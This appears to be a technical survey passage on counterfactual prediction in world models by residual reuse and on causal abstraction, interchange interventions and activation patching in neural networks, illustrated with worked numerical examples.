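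The method was tested on 108 synthetic configurations, with symmetric and skewed noise. When the direction flipped at a threshold, its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for three alternatives, including a monotone triangular model. When the direction changed smoothly, the errors were 0.10 and 0.59. The method identified the direction correctly about 97% of the time. In a separate test that varied how often the direction flipped, its advantage was small when flips were infrequent, with errors of 0.48 and 0.58 at one low flip rate.

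CausalInverter had mixed results on two tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In a door-opening task, where contact often reverses the effect of a disturbance, it correctly predicted success or failure in all 32 counterfactual cases, as did two standard neural networks. Over three random seeds it averaged 96%, compared with 71% for a flow model and 55% for a transformer. In a pushing task with fewer reversals, it scored 56%, while a plain linear model scored 75%. For both tasks, Tan and colleagues replaced the flexible version of CausalInverter with a set of regularised linear regressions, so the results are only indirect evidence for the theory.

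If a scalar mechanism is monotone in the noise at each setting but its direction is unknown, a few shared-noise pairs can identify the coupling. The trial gives the outcome distribution at each setting, so the only unknown is whether ranks stay the same or reverse relative to a reference setting. One exact pair determines this for each setting, unless the outcome is the median. In the normal example, a case that yields 1 at x = 0 yields either 5 or 1 at x = 1, and observing which one determines the coupling for every other case. With 100 settings, 99 pairs are enough, one for each setting other than the reference.

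## Carrying the observed residual into the other world

Monotonicity and optimal transport each choose a coupling by a general rule. In many physical systems, knowing how the forces act can give an approximate coupling. *Counterfactual World Models* develops this idea for its boat in a hidden current. From a given starting point, the world model predicts the average outcome μ(a) of each action a. If the boat takes action a and ends up at y, the estimate for another action a′ is

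ŷ(a′) = y + μ(a′) − μ(a).

This is called residual reuse, because it adds the observed residual, y − μ(a), to the prediction for the other action.

Suppose the boat moves one length through the water and the possible currents average out to zero. The model predicts that the boat will end up at (1, 0) if it heads east and (0, 1) if it heads north, measured in boat lengths east and north of the start. The boat heads east and ends up at (1.3, −0.2), so the residual is (0.3, −0.2). Adding this residual to the northward prediction gives an estimate of (0.3, 0.8) for where the boat would have ended up if it had headed north.

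The estimate is exactly right if the current is the same everywhere. If the current to the north is slightly weaker and would have pushed the boat by (0.25, −0.15), the boat would have reached (0.25, 0.85). The estimate is off by 0.07 boat lengths in that case, compared with 0.29 for the model's own prediction of (0, 1). In the paper's simulated example, with eddies 10 to 20 boat lengths long, the median error across headings was 0.14 boat lengths with the residual and 0.47 without it.

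The world model would give a different answer if it simulated both headings from scratch. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two plausible futures under two actions can still fail as a counterfactual if hidden background factors differ between them. Here the hidden factor is the current, and reusing the observed residual keeps it the same in both futures.

The difference μ(a′) − μ(a) must also equal the average causal effect of changing the action. It may not if the training records come from a skipper who felt the current and steered against it, because the heading then depends on the current.

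### Exact when noise and action add

Suppose Y = m(a) + q(U). The average of q(U) is the same under both actions, so μ(a′) − μ(a) equals m(a′) − m(a), which is the effect on every case. The rule is then the additive-noise transport from the earlier table of bijective mechanisms, but q doesn't have to be injective. In the earlier mechanism Y = X + U², an outcome of 7 at X = 3 means that U is either 2 or −2, and the outcome at X = 5 is 9 for both values.

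For any mechanism, subtracting the true outcome from the estimate gives

ŷ(a′) − Y(a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a)] − (Y(a′) − Y(a)).

The error from reusing the residual is the average effect minus the case's effect, so the mean squared error is the variance of the individual effects. In the normal example from the previous section, a case with an outcome of 1 at x = 0 gets a predicted outcome of 4 at x = 1, halfway between the average of 3 and the increasing mechanism's 5. The mean squared error over all cases is 1 if the mechanism is increasing and 9 if it is decreasing. Predicting the average outcome at x = 1 for every case would give an error of 4, so carrying the residual over reduces the error only if the mechanism is increasing.

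The interaction ratio expresses this comparison:

ρ = Var(Y(a′) − Y(a)) / Var(Y(a′)).

The denominator is the smallest mean squared error possible without seeing the outcome, so residual reuse with exact averages has a lower mean squared error than any prediction that ignores the outcome whenever ρ is below 1. Here ρ is 0.25 for the increasing mechanism and 2.25 for the decreasing one.

### The mixed derivative

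Individual effects vary only if the action and the noise interact. For a smooth mechanism f(a, u), the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂u measures how much a small change in the noise alters the effect of a small change in the action. Adding it up over the actions between a and a′, and over the noise values between u and the average noise, gives the gap between the effects at those two noise values. If the mixed derivative is never larger than K in size, then

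E[(ŷ(a′) − Y(a′))²] ≤ K²(a′ − a)² Var(U).

Let f(a, u) = a + u + 0.1au, where the noise u has mean zero and the mixed derivative is 0.1 everywhere. When u = 2, the outcome at a = 1 is 3.2. Residual reuse predicts 3.2 + 3 − 1 = 5.2 at a = 3, but the true outcome is 5.6. The missing 0.4 is 0.1 × 2 × 2, the mixed derivative times the change in the action times the noise.

Even when the noise is strong, carrying the residual over can still predict better than ignoring the observed outcome. If each unit of noise changes the outcome at a′ by at least κ, then ρ is at most (K|a′ − a|/κ)², whatever the noise variance. In the example, κ is 1.3 at a = 3, so ρ is about 0.024.

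A learned world model adds its own error, but only through the difference between its two predictions. If it places the boat 0.2 lengths too far north under both headings, the errors cancel.

### Separate forces over a short time

At any given position, the boat's motor and the current simply add. They interact only because the motor takes the boat to places where the current is different. Suppose the boat moves along a line from s = 0, the motor gives it speed a, and the current is ε(1 + gs):

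ds/dt = a + ε(1 + gs).

After a short time h, its position is approximately

h(a + ε) + ½gh²ε(a + ε).

Only the term ½gh²aε contains both a and ε. One factor of h comes from how far the motor has moved the boat, and the other from how long the altered current has acted on it. With g = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, raising a by 2 directly moves the boat 2 units further in one unit of time, and the interaction adds 0.05. In half the time, the direct effect halves to 1 and the interaction falls to a quarter of its size, 0.0125.

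The paper's theorem covers systems in which the action and the disturbance have separate first-order effects and everything else has a root-mean-square size of at most Ch². The mean squared error of residual reuse is then at most 4C²h⁴. Every outcome approaches the starting point as h shrinks, so even a prediction that the boat stays still has a small error. It is therefore more useful to compare the error with the variance that the disturbance causes. If different disturbances have clearly different effects, that variance shrinks only as h², so the error as a fraction of it falls as h².

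A matching lower bound holds for unpaired data. Even an estimator that knows the exact distribution of outcomes for every action, starting point and duration, and sees the one outcome, can't guarantee a mean squared error below

4C²h⁴/(1 + C²h²)

over all such systems with actions between −1 and 1. For C = 1 and h = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.000400 and the lower bound 0.000396. If the disturbance's first-order effect has variance 1, no method can guarantee an error below 3.9% of the disturbance variance, and residual reuse guarantees at most 4.9%.

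The proof uses two systems that rotate the disturbance in opposite directions as the boat moves, much like the action-dependent relabellings described earlier. The result describes the worst case, so errors can be smaller if we know something about the particular mechanism or have shared-noise pairs.

### Measuring the interaction with reruns

The theorem does not determine how short a transition has to be for a particular system. Shared-noise pairs from a simulator can establish that the interaction is small, which unpaired data can't do. Pairs for many different disturbances give ρ directly, without a learned model.

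*Counterfactual World Models* uses such pairs to test the theory. For a pendulum with uncertain damping, ρ fell in proportion to h², as predicted. In a simulated robot hand whose motors had a hidden offset in their target position, longer transitions reduced the ratio, from 0.19 at 0.04 seconds to 0.0008 at 0.32 seconds, because the motors settled at roughly the commanded position plus the offset.

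For the boat, ρ was about 0.000002 when the shortest eddies were 1,000 boat lengths long, 0.08 at 5 lengths, and 0.49 at 1.25 lengths. The eddies' drift speed hardly affected ρ, because the boat meets the current at the same moments under either heading. On a real machine, trying two actions while the same fault persists might produce similar pairs.

### Tests on simulated images

The main experiments use pictures from simulators of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching robot arm and a moving glass of water. Each simulator has a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target. A frozen encoder, which is an image network whose weights stay fixed, turns each picture into a list of numbers. The experiments use two sizes of DINOv2 and one masked autoencoder as encoders. A world model learns to predict the next list by training on about 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator, none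 of which contains a counterfactual outcome. A readout network converts the lists into physical quantities such as joint angles, and residual reuse works on these quantities.

For the test, the simulator reruns each event with the same disturbance and three other actions. The measure is R², which is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the true counterfactual outcomes. A perfect prediction scores 100%, and always predicting the overall mean scores 0%.

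| Prediction | R² across the four simulators |
|---|---|
| World model without the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| Oracle that knows the simulator and the full state, but not the disturbance | 49–51% |
| Copy of the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Residual reuse | 86–96% |

The oracle scores about 50% because the disturbances were set to cause about half of the variance. Residual reuse beats it even with a much less accurate model of the dynamics, because it uses the observed outcome, which includes the disturbance's effect. When the residual came from a different disturbance, R² dropped to between −15% and 6%.

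Most of the remaining error comes from the learned model. When exact averages from the simulator replaced it, residual reuse scored at least 98% on all four tasks. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, residual reuse scored 71–74% with the standard amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much, compared with 52% for the oracle.

The readout needs training pictures labelled with physical quantities. The correction doesn't need those labels when it is applied directly to the encoder's numbers, and this version still gave 73–94% on the first four simulators.

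These tasks suit the method because most of the disturbances are simple offsets and the commands control the scored quantities fairly directly. The paper uses two other simulators, a racetrack and a block-pushing task, only as diagnostics because they failed its checks on whether the pictures reveal the disturbance or the scored quantities.

### Choosing an action in hindsight

In hindsight planning, the planner sees the outcome of one action and must find the action that would have reached a given goal in the same event. The simulator then replays the event with the chosen action. The planner succeeds if the new outcome is within 0.2 standard deviations of the goal.

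Across the five simulators and two encoders, residual reuse succeeded in 35–69% of events. The same world model succeeded in 9–25% when it was not given the outcome. An oracle planner given the simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. That oracle minimises the expected squared distance to the goal, so another planner without the outcome might succeed more often. An oracle that was also given the disturbance always succeeded.

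A residual helps with later actions only if the disturbance lasts. When one fault persisted over three further steps, reusing the residual raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each step had a new disturbance, reuse changed the success rate by between −4 and 6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered the success rate by 4–15 points, because the residual then contained only the model's error.

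### Where the rule fails

**Disturbances that scale the command.** Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of every command, while the average motor delivers 90%. A command of 1 produces 0.8 instead of the predicted 0.9, so the residual is −0.1. For a command of −1, residual reuse adds this to the world model's prediction of −0.9 and gets −1.0. The true result is −0.8, so the world model alone would have half the error. Shorter transitions don't help, because the interaction and the effect of the wear shrink at the same rate. If we knew that wear multiplies the command, we could infer the 80% from the first outcome and correctly predict −0.8.

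With this kind of fault in the robot hand, ρ was about 2. Reusing the residual after the readout scored between −13% and −12%, while the world model alone scored 41–42%.

In the block-pushing task, a small disturbance can decide whether the pusher touches the block. If it misses, the block stays still, and its position doesn't show how another push would have gone. For the block's velocities, ρ was between 1.5 and 1.9. Even with exact simulator averages, residual reuse scored between −44% and 6%, while predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20–39%.

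**Folded coordinates.** The cosine of a vehicle's pitch is the same whether its nose points 10° up or 10° down. Suppose one command tilts the nose up by 20°, another tilts it down by 20°, and a hidden disturbance adds 10° to either. The first command gives 30°, with a cosine of 0.87. If disturbances in both directions are equally likely, the average cosine is the same under both commands, so residual reuse predicts 0.87 for the second command too. But the second command would give −10°, with a cosine of 0.98. On the underwater vehicle, ρ was 1.67 for the cosine of the pitch and 0 for its sine, so recording the sine instead was enough to fix the problem.

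Residual reuse fails on raw pixels for a similar reason. The current shifts the boat's edges, but adding the difference between two average pictures leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat. Even with a uniform current, where residual reuse is exact in position, ρ was 2.13 in pixels.

### Training on the pairs themselves

A model doesn't need to assume additive noise if a simulator can supply training pairs that share the same noise. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a network to take an observed transition and a new action, and predict the outcome under the same noise. They prove that ideal training recovers the true counterfactual distribution for the kinds of transitions in the training data, provided that the network can represent it. The network learns a distribution because one outcome may not reveal all the noise, as when several noise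 values produce the same outcome.

When there are no pairs, Kim and colleagues infer the noise inside a diffusion world model and reuse it under the new action. Their exactness result covers a structural causal model that fits the data, which may not be the model that generated the data. This is enough for their purpose, which is to train an agent by comparing the reward it earned with the rewards other actions would have earned under the same noise. A wrong coupling may make this comparison more variable, but under their conditions it doesn't bias the average direction in which training changes the agent.

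## Causal abstraction: recovering a network's high-level mechanism

We already know every neuron-level mechanism in a trained neural network with no randomness. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, so anyone with the weights can compute what it would do under any intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that this neuron-level description accounts for all of the network's behaviour but doesn't help people understand the principles behind it. We still don't know whether a simpler causal model, with a few variables that people understand, also describes the network correctly. In a network that does arithmetic, such a variable might be a carried digit or a partial sum.

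The input serves as the exogenous noise, as in the earlier reruns of a network, so an original run and an altered run on the same input form a shared-noise pair.

### Detail that the high-level variables leave out

Suppose a network adds 27 and 64 and answers 91. Our high-level model has one intermediate variable, C, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The answer also depends on the digits themselves, so over many inputs the digits act like noise in the mechanism from C to the answer. For a single input the digits are fixed, so changing C from 1 to 0 should lower the answer by 10, to 81.

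This prediction assumes that the intervention changes only C. But suppose one neuron stores the whole sum of the ones digits, which is 11 here. To switch off the carry, we might copy in the neuron's value from the sum 18 + 11, where it is 9. The answer would then be 89, because we would have changed the last digit as well as the carry. Setting the neuron to 1 would give 81. Both settings make C equal 0, but they give different ones digits, which C does not record.

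*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) defines an error measure that can detect such differences. The measure holds the exogenous value fixed, applies corresponding interventions to the detailed and simple models, and compares their outputs. Averaging over the exogenous value before comparing would test only interventional agreement. For the earlier mechanism Y = X xor U, a simple model that returns U regardless of X would pass the averaged test but be wrong whenever X = 1.

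### Intervening and then abstracting

Let L be the network and H the high-level model. We need three translations: δ turns an input of L into an input of H, τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and ω turns an intervention on L into one on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input b and every intervention i in a stated set,

τ(L_i(b)) = H_ω(i)(δ(b)).

On the left, we intervene in the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, then run the simple model. The two results must be the same. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses this form of the definition. Meeting this requirement doesn't by itself make a model useful because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit is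 an abstraction of itself.

Most work on networks uses constructive abstractions, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to no group.

We also have to choose which interventions to test. In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a source input, record the activations of one group, and insert them while running the network on a base input. The high-level model predicts the result because it gives the corresponding variable's value for the source input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that passing all such tests amounts to a constructive abstraction restricted to the values that these swaps can insert. The tests don't cover other values, such as an activation that no input produces.

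### A swap in an addition network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its two hidden neurons compute h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z, and its output is h₁ + h₂. The high-level model computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. We align P with h₁ and perform one interchange intervention.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source input (4, 1, 7) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
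| Base input, with h₁ from the source | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The high-level model takes P = 5 from the source and Z = 3 from the base, so it also predicts 8. The two agree for every other choice of inputs too.

A rival model first computes Q = Y + Z and then adds X. With Q = 8 from the source and X = 1 from the base, it predicts 9. Aligning Q with some other function of the hidden neurons can't make the rival match the network. The base inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 3, so after the same swap the network must return the same output for both, but the rival predicts 9 for the first and 10 for the second. We can therefore learn which two numbers this network adds first by intervening on its hidden layer.

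Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose instead that h₁ = 3P + 2Z, h₂ = 2P + Z, and the output is h₁ − h₂, which is again P + Z. Copying h₁ alone from the source gives an output of 29 − 9 = 20, which matches neither model. We can instead compute P = 2h₂ − h₁ and Z = 2h₁ − 3h₂, set P to 5, keep Z at 3, and convert back. This gives h₁ = 21, h₂ = 13 and an output of 8.

Distributed alignment search automates this step. It trains an invertible map, usually a rotation of the activations, so that swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs that the high-level model predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps for which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

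Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. In the first four layers, they could swap each number separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, the causal model with P = X + Y did better than those that first add Y and Z or X and Z, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can't use Z while it processes Y, but none of the three fitted perfectly. A causal model whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, which shows only that the 256 dimensions they swapped can carry the input's whole effect on the answer.

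One approach is to let different simple models apply to different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained. The combined model becomes less accurate as it covers more inputs.

### Recoding a variable without changing its meaning

Even a perfect abstraction doesn't identify the scale or names of its variables. In the addition model, we could replace P by P′ = 2P + 1 and compute the output as (P′ − 1)/2 + Z, and every prediction would stay the same. Relabelling the noise in the same way in every world also leaves the predictions unchanged.

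We have similar freedom in how we encode the low-level groups. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that if we recode each group with its own invertible map and then rearrange the coordinates, every constructive abstraction built on those groups still holds, as long as we update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other recoding breaks at least one such abstraction.

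Their counterexample mixes two bits from different groups, replacing (x₁, x₂) by (x₁ xor x₂, x₂). Setting x₁ to 0 in the old coordinates copies the second bit into the first in the new ones, so the operation no longer sets a variable to a constant. A recoding that mixes groups can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, if a concept is the xor of two bits, xoring the same outside bit into both leaves the concept unchanged.

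Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether an edit to one network carries over to another. They trained autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct them, on synthetic observations with two known concepts. They excluded six of the ten recipient networks because these reconstructed the data too poorly. In the other four, the transferred edits gave a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. The test was favourable because the networks had the same additive structure as the data. Many settings of a group represented the same concept value, so the researchers chose the setting closest to the current state.

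### Several algorithms for one network

If the addition network instead stores x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them all in the last step, each of three high-level models correctly predicts the result of its own swap on the same base and source inputs as before.

| Intermediate variable | Neurons copied from the source | Hidden values after the swap | Output | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
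| X + Y | 1 and 2 | 4, 1, 3 | 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Y + Z | 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 7 | 9 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| X + Z | 1 and 3 | 4, 2, 7 | 13 | 11 + 2 = 13 |

All three models fit perfectly for every input, although the network never computes any of these partial sums on its own. A finer model with X, Y and Z as separate intermediate variables predicts the results of all three swaps. It also predicts the result of copying only the first neuron, which none of the three coarser models covers.

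In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes xor with two hidden layers of three neurons each. A network can compute xor as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute xor correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then labelled each circuit's neurons with logic gates that matched their activations, and found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit. The large number is not very surprising, because the labellings only had to be consistent with the circuit's ordinary computation. Their other search was stricter because it used interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy starting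 from two candidate algorithms, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

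In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter for predicting or controlling the network, since several explanations can serve equally well. To identify the algorithm the network runs, they recommend stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and giving a causal reason for leaving out any component.

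### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In the first addition network, we could rule out the rival model because two inputs led to the same hidden state. A layer that gives every input its own hidden state offers no such protection. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if we allow arbitrary invertible maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions whose values come from actual inputs. The theorem makes these assumptions:

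- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the hidden state determines the input, so a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables from the hidden state. Under the third, the map can also give a hidden state that produces the required output after a swap. In effect, the map can contain a lookup table for the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding.

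Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and must answer yes if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the network represented the comparisons. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

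The second task is to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a key. Bob gave it to", where the right continuation is Ann. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the maps succeeded even where the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task doesn't hold.

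Testing such a map on new material can expose it. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names rather than captured a general variable for their order.

Another response is to restrict the maps. As the largest model trained, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start, while linear maps became more accurate roughly in step with the model's performance. The linear result seems more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. They recommend linear maps when the analyst has reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, the analyst has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity.

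Whether that belief is reasonable depends on the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found small recurrent networks that clearly did so. The paper treats the choice of maps as part of the broader question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that the network implements an algorithm.

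### Misleading features in linear maps

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment. A language model correctly chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. We add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

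Let g be this neuron's activation, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the model's activation for grammatical number; the model outputs "are" when n is positive. Both nouns are singular, so n is −0.5 for both. If we rotate the coordinates by 45° and swap only the coordinate along g + n, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the state moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the output changes from "is" to "are". The map created this link between gender and the verb, though the swap makes it look as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

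Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can always combine two such directions if the inputs form tight enough clusters, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found a more plausible example in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations alone had failed to locate the carry, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions succeeded. When they moved the activations within these two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. Although the two dimensions were enough to control the answer, the model hardly needed them to add. Deleting both reduced accuracy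 only to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

This is strong evidence against the feature, though not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. For comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to find grammatical number, which the model does use to choose verbs. There, the direction that separated the inputs also steered the output, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. A high score on swaps therefore needs support from other tests. For the added gender neuron, checking the weights is enough, because it has no outgoing connections and so cannot affect the output.

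### Finding the variables from before-and-after pairs

So far we have proposed the high-level variables ourselves and then looked for them. Discovering the variables from pictures or other raw measurements is harder. In one approach, each data point is a pair of pictures taken before and after a random intervention that the learner doesn't observe. The targeted variables get new values from fresh noise, and the others keep their old noise.

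Brehmer and colleagues proved in 2022 that such pairs can identify the whole causal graph and each hidden variable, up to an invertible recoding of each variable. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) point out that this requires strong assumptions, namely that the learner knows the number of variables in advance and that every variable is sometimes the only target of an intervention.

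Suppose the pictures show a lamp and a wall, and the lamp's horizontal position a and height b both affect the wall's brightness. Some interventions move the lamp, which also changes the wall's brightness, and others repaint the wall, which doesn't move the lamp. The pairs therefore show that the lamp affects the wall and not the reverse. But if every intervention on the lamp changes both a and b, then a + b and a − b describe its position equally well, so the data identify the position as one two-dimensional variable but don't identify its separate coordinates.

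Li and colleagues allow interventions on arbitrary sets of variables instead of requiring each intervention to target a single variable. They give a graphical criterion for how detailed a model can be identified from the pairs, based on which sets the interventions target. In general, the model identified is an abstraction of the true one, as with the lamp. Their method needs both pictures of each pair. Methods that use unpaired data don't, but they usually need to know which experiment each picture came from.

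Some counterfactuals don't require us to recover the hidden variables at all. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals for Invertible Latent Causal Models*, ask, for example, what a medical scan from hospital A would have looked like at hospital B. In their models, hospital d turns noise into hidden variables by an invertible function f_d, and a function g shared by all hospitals turns these into an image. For a scan x, the counterfactual is

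g(f_B(f_A⁻¹(g⁻¹(x)))).

If we scramble the hidden variables with any invertible function h and adjust the model to match, g becomes g ∘ h⁻¹ and each f_d becomes h ∘ f_d. Every h cancels in the formula, so the predicted scan stays the same. We can also relabel the noise if we do it the same way for every hospital. Zhou and colleagues prove that two of their models give the same counterfactuals exactly when the models differ only by such changes. But their method uses unpaired scans, and many models that match each hospital's scans give different counterfactuals. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that the hospitals differ in only a few mechanisms.

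In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn a high-level model from low-level measurements, without an expert's hypothesis. They show that if the low-level causal graph has low rank, which roughly means that a few hidden factors can summarise its connections, these factors form a causal abstraction. They also give conditions under which the factors can be identified from the data.

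### Variables that lose relevant detail

The definition of abstraction fails if two low-level settings map to the same high-level value but have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which includes both LDL and HDL. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which component is raised. Xia and Bareinboim call the requirement that settings with the same high-level value have the same effects the abstract invariance condition.

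The main example concerns two insurance companies with three plans. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3 but only 10% under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and an analyst records only the price category.

| Company | Customers on plan 1 | Customers on plan 2 | Customers on plan 3 | Approval rate for cheap plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% | 50% | 74% |
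| Second | 10% | 40% | 50% | 26% |

The analyst wants to know what would happen if everyone had a cheap plan. The approval rate would be 90% if that meant plan 1 for everyone, and 10% if it meant plan 2. If each company kept its usual mix of the two plans, and both companies had the same number of customers, the approval rate would be 50%.

Xia and Bareinboim make such questions well defined by splitting each variable into a part that the high-level model keeps and a part that it loses. The lost part becomes an unobserved influence on the variables downstream. Setting the high-level variable to "cheap" then means choosing randomly between plans 1 and 2. The lost detail acts like noise, but it depends on the company, because the first company's cheap plans are mostly plan 1 and the second company's are mostly plan 2. The high-level model must therefore let the company affect approval directly,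 although in the detailed model the company affects approval only through the plan.

The problem is harder for an individual customer. Suppose she has plan 3 and we ask whether the insurer would have approved her claim under a cheap plan. The answer may depend on which cheap plan she would have had, and we can't infer that from her present plan. Beckers proposes taking such counterfactual probabilities from the detailed model and accepting that the high-level model may not be a structural causal model at all. This still requires a probability for each low-level intervention that could implement the high-level one. He notes that Pearl considered the same problem in 2017 and concluded that any precise answer requires ad hoc assumptions.

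In a neural network, the experimenter can choose the low-level intervention and report it. The carry variable from the start of this section violates the abstract invariance condition. Setting the ones-digit neuron to 1 or 9 switches off the carry, but 1 gives 81 and 9 gives 89. Adding the last digit to the high-level model as a second variable removes the ambiguity.

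## Activation patching as a clamp experiment

Researchers also use interchange interventions, called activation patching in this setting, to find which parts of a language model are responsible for a behaviour. They replace one component's output on a prompt with its output on another prompt, the donor, and record how the answer changes. The runs share their noise because the prompt stays the same, but each run gives the answer for only one combination of internal activations. Which combinations we can reach depends on whether downstream components recompute or stay clamped.

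### Two sites and four experiments

Let A and B be two sites, meaning components whose outputs we can replace, with A's output feeding B. We summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b. Suppose the unpatched model has a = 1 and b = 3 on our prompt, and B follows b = 2a + 1 whenever it recomputes. The donor outputs are 2 for A and 6 for B.

| Experiment | State (a, b) | States within reach with other donors |
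|---|---|---|
| Patch A, let B recompute | (2, 5) | The sloping line b = 2a + 1 |
| Patch A, clamp B at 3 | (2, 3) | The horizontal line b = 3 |
| Patch B alone | (1, 6) | The vertical line a = 1 |
| Patch both | (2, 6) | The whole plane |

On a graph, the three lines cross at the unpatched state, (1, 3). We have to patch both sites to reach a point off all three.

Most studies patch one site at a time and let everything downstream recompute, which covers the sloping and vertical lines. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what such data leave open. Suppose one hypothesis says that the model's output is a + b, and a rival says that it is

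a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a − 1).

The factor a − 1 is zero on the vertical line, and b − 2a − 1 is zero on the sloping line. The two hypotheses therefore agree on every single-site experiment, whatever donors we use, but if we patch both sites, the first predicts 8 and the second predicts 9.

To define the blind space of an experiment, we choose a class of hypotheses, such as all polynomials up to some degree. The blind space contains every difference between two hypotheses in the class that is zero at every state the experiment reaches. It depends only on those states once the class is chosen, so we can compute it before looking at any outputs.

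In general, let the connection be b = ma + c and the unpatched state (a₀, b₀). A polynomial that is zero on the whole vertical line must have a factor a − a₀, and one that is zero on the whole sloping line must have a factor b − ma − c. The blind space of single-site patching with recomputing therefore consists of the multiples of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

If we clamp B at b₀ while patching A, the horizontal line replaces the sloping one, and the blind space consists of the multiples of

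(a − a₀)(b − b₀).

This is the ordinary product interaction, which textbooks on experimental design say we can't detect by varying one factor at a time. Unless m is zero, each design can detect the term that the other misses:

| State | Value of (a − 1)(b − 2a − 1) | Value of (a − 1)(b − 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A patched, B recomputes: (2, 5) | 0 | 2 |
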